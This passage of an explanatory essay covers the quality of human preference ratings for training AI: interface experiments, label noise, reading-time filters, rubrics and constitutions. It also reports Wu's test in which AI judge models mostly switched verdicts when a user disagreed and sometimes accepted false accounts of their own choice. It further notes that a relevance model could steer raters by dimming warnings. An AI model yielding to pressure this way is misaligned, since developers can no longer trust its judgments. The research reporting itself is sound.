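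In the human test, 160 people from Prolific each made five comparisons with the new interface and five with an ordinary one. Accuracy was 66.3% with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one, and each comparison took 18 seconds longer on average with the new interface. Among people who weren't always fully certain of their choices, the gain in accuracy was 6.4 percentage points. Some participants found the claims distracting for simple questions and more useful for complicated ones.

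"Accurate" here means matching the labels in HH-RLHF, many of which are probably wrong. If a quarter are wrong, and the participants' mistakes were unrelated to the label errors, true accuracy would have risen from about 73% to 83%, a gain twice as large as the one measured. But the study used only ten different comparisons, so the effect could be quite different on others.

A smaller test with 36 people removed either the gray shading or the connecting lines. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the lines and about 63% without the shading. With 108 comparisons per version, these differences are too small to show which feature helped.

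The same people did better within half an hour, so a permanent loss of ability can't explain all of their earlier mistakes. But the interface also helped them by finding the matching claims and dimming the rest, so we can learn little from this result about whether their attention was weaker than it would have been twenty years ago.

The interface also lets an AI model influence raters' judgments. If the relevance model dims a warning at the end of an answer, raters may be more likely to miss it. Shi and colleagues kept the claims close to the original wording partly to limit this risk. They also say the design doesn't suit judgments about tone, style or coherence, which require reading the text as a whole.

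*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) goes a step further and measures how better conditions for raters affect a trained model. The same raters labeled three similar sets of comparisons with different amounts of help, and the researchers used each set to improve a reward model:

| What raters had | Improvement in the reward model's score |
|---|---:|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| Guidelines and notes on the type of question | 1.1 points |
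| Search engines and other AI models as well | 3.2 points |

With full support, the same people's labels were worth eight times as much as when they just read and chose. This suggests that the raters themselves were not the main obstacle. A careful reader often can't tell whether a confident claim is true without looking it up. The largest gain may also partly reflect the opinions of the AI models that raters consulted, rather than better human judgment alone.

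### Reading time as a filter

De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging labels as possibly low-quality when the rater read unusually fast. They haven't tested whether dropping such labels or giving them less weight improves a reward model.

PreferRead's raters read more slowly when they disagreed, so a developer who gave slow labels more weight could end up favoring pairs that people found confusing. Comparing each rater's reading time with that of others who judged the same pair would be fairer, because reading an easy pair quickly wouldn't look like carelessness.

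A minimum time is easier to defend. Nobody reads two 140-word answers in four seconds, and Shi and colleagues already excluded people who took less than ten seconds per response. But raters who know about a minimum can leave the page open while they look at their phones. Recording cursor movements as well would make this harder, but it would also mean closer surveillance of people who may already dislike the job.

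### How much training still depends on raters

Companies still use crowdworkers, so all this still matters. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks technology companies' policies, quotes a passage from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's document about the model's training and testing. In it, Anthropic says it uses data work platforms to hire people for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (trying to make a model misbehave). The system card for the newer Claude Opus 5 also has a section on crowdworkers.

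According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the training data for the Claude 4 models in 2025 included material from labeling services, paid contractors and users who had agreed to share their data. The report shows that human work goes into the models, but not how much worse they would be without it.

Companies can train AI with fewer human ratings in several ways. Having a program check the results reduces the need for ratings the most. It removes raters from the training loop for tasks such as coding and arithmetic, though someone still has to write good tests.

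Many tasks have no single correct answer, but an expert can list the features of a good one. A doctor might write that a good answer about a painkiller must give the maximum daily dose and warn people with liver disease. An AI judge can then score thousands of answers against this list, which developers call a rubric. The expert has to concentrate for perhaps twenty minutes instead of reading every answer, and a company can afford to have a colleague review that much work. But if the expert forgets a dangerous drug interaction, answers that leave it out can still get full marks.

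Written principles apply the same idea to values. Toloka's *Claude models explained*, a blog post from a company that sells human data, reports that Anthropic uses its published constitution for Claude to help generate preference rankings. In the original 2022 method, a model criticized and revised its own answers according to written principles, then produced the comparisons for reinforcement learning. The staff who write such principles have far more influence than any crowdworker, so their attention matters more, but they are few enough to read the text carefully many times.

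Ordinary raters are left mostly with questions whose answers nobody can write down in advance, such as whether a joke is funny, a condolence letter sounds sincere or a refusal feels insulting. Many of the answers depend on tone, which DxHF doesn't help with, and on personal taste, which golden questions can't check.

### AI judges and pressure

Rubrics and principles usually need an AI judge to apply them, and developers commonly evaluate judges by how often they agree with people. A developer who trusts the human labels can therefore choose the less accurate of two judges. Suppose the labels are wrong on 25 of 100 pairs. A perfect judge agrees with 75 of the labels. A judge that repeats 15 of the human mistakes but is right on the other 85 pairs agrees with 90. A judge can learn to repeat human mistakes only if they follow a pattern, such as a preference for long or confident answers.

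Wu, whose experiment with swapped answers caught so many human raters, also tested 15 AI models as judges on 200 pairs from HH-RLHF. Each model chose an answer and explained why. Wu then replied in one of three ways:

- by calmly stating that the model had preferred the answer it had actually rejected
- by saying that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider
- by correctly repeating the model's choice, as a control

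Nine of the models almost never accepted the false statement about their choice, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Pressure from someone who disagreed had a much larger effect, with the median model switching to the other answer 91.4% of the time. That figure covers 13 models because a coding error spoiled this part of Wu's test for the other two. So models that reliably pointed out a false record of their choice still abandoned the choice when someone disagreed.

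Even the resistance to false statements was partly superficial. When Wu repeated the test without letting the models write down their reasons first, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, and three other models also did significantly worse. Six still rejected it almost every time, apparently because they looked at the two answers again. Models also gave in more easily when their first choice had disagreed with the human label, which Wu takes as a sign of a weak preference.

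The 91.4% shouldn't be read as an error rate for AI judges, because in training a judge normally scores an answer once and nobody argues with it. Many pairs in HH-RLHF are close in quality, so switching may be reasonable. Wu didn't put human raters under the same pressure, and a crowdworker might also switch if the person paying them said the other answer was much better. Most of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, are old by now, and newer ones may switch less often.

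Still, people can pressure a model judge without meaning to. When a developer questions a surprising verdict, the model may simply agree instead of reassessing the answer. If a model changes its verdicts when people push back, it might also favor an answer that includes a confident statement of its own correctness, though Wu didn't test this. So a model may not judge independently even though it reads every word.

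### Whether experts are exempt

The experts and staff who replace crowdworkers also use phones and feeds. The office workers and software developers in the studies of screen switching are more like experts than like most crowdworkers. Some of the medical students whom Mohammed and colleagues surveyed about short videos may one day review medical answers for AI companies.

Highly educated people don't read every word either, as Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found in an eye-tracking study and Dhanorkar and colleagues found in interviews with developers.

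These studies measured switching, reading or reviewing, and none compared experts' time on feeds with the quality of their ratings. Experts probably have an advantage, but it may come more from knowledge than from attention. A pharmacist who skims can notice an impossible dose that a careful layperson would miss.
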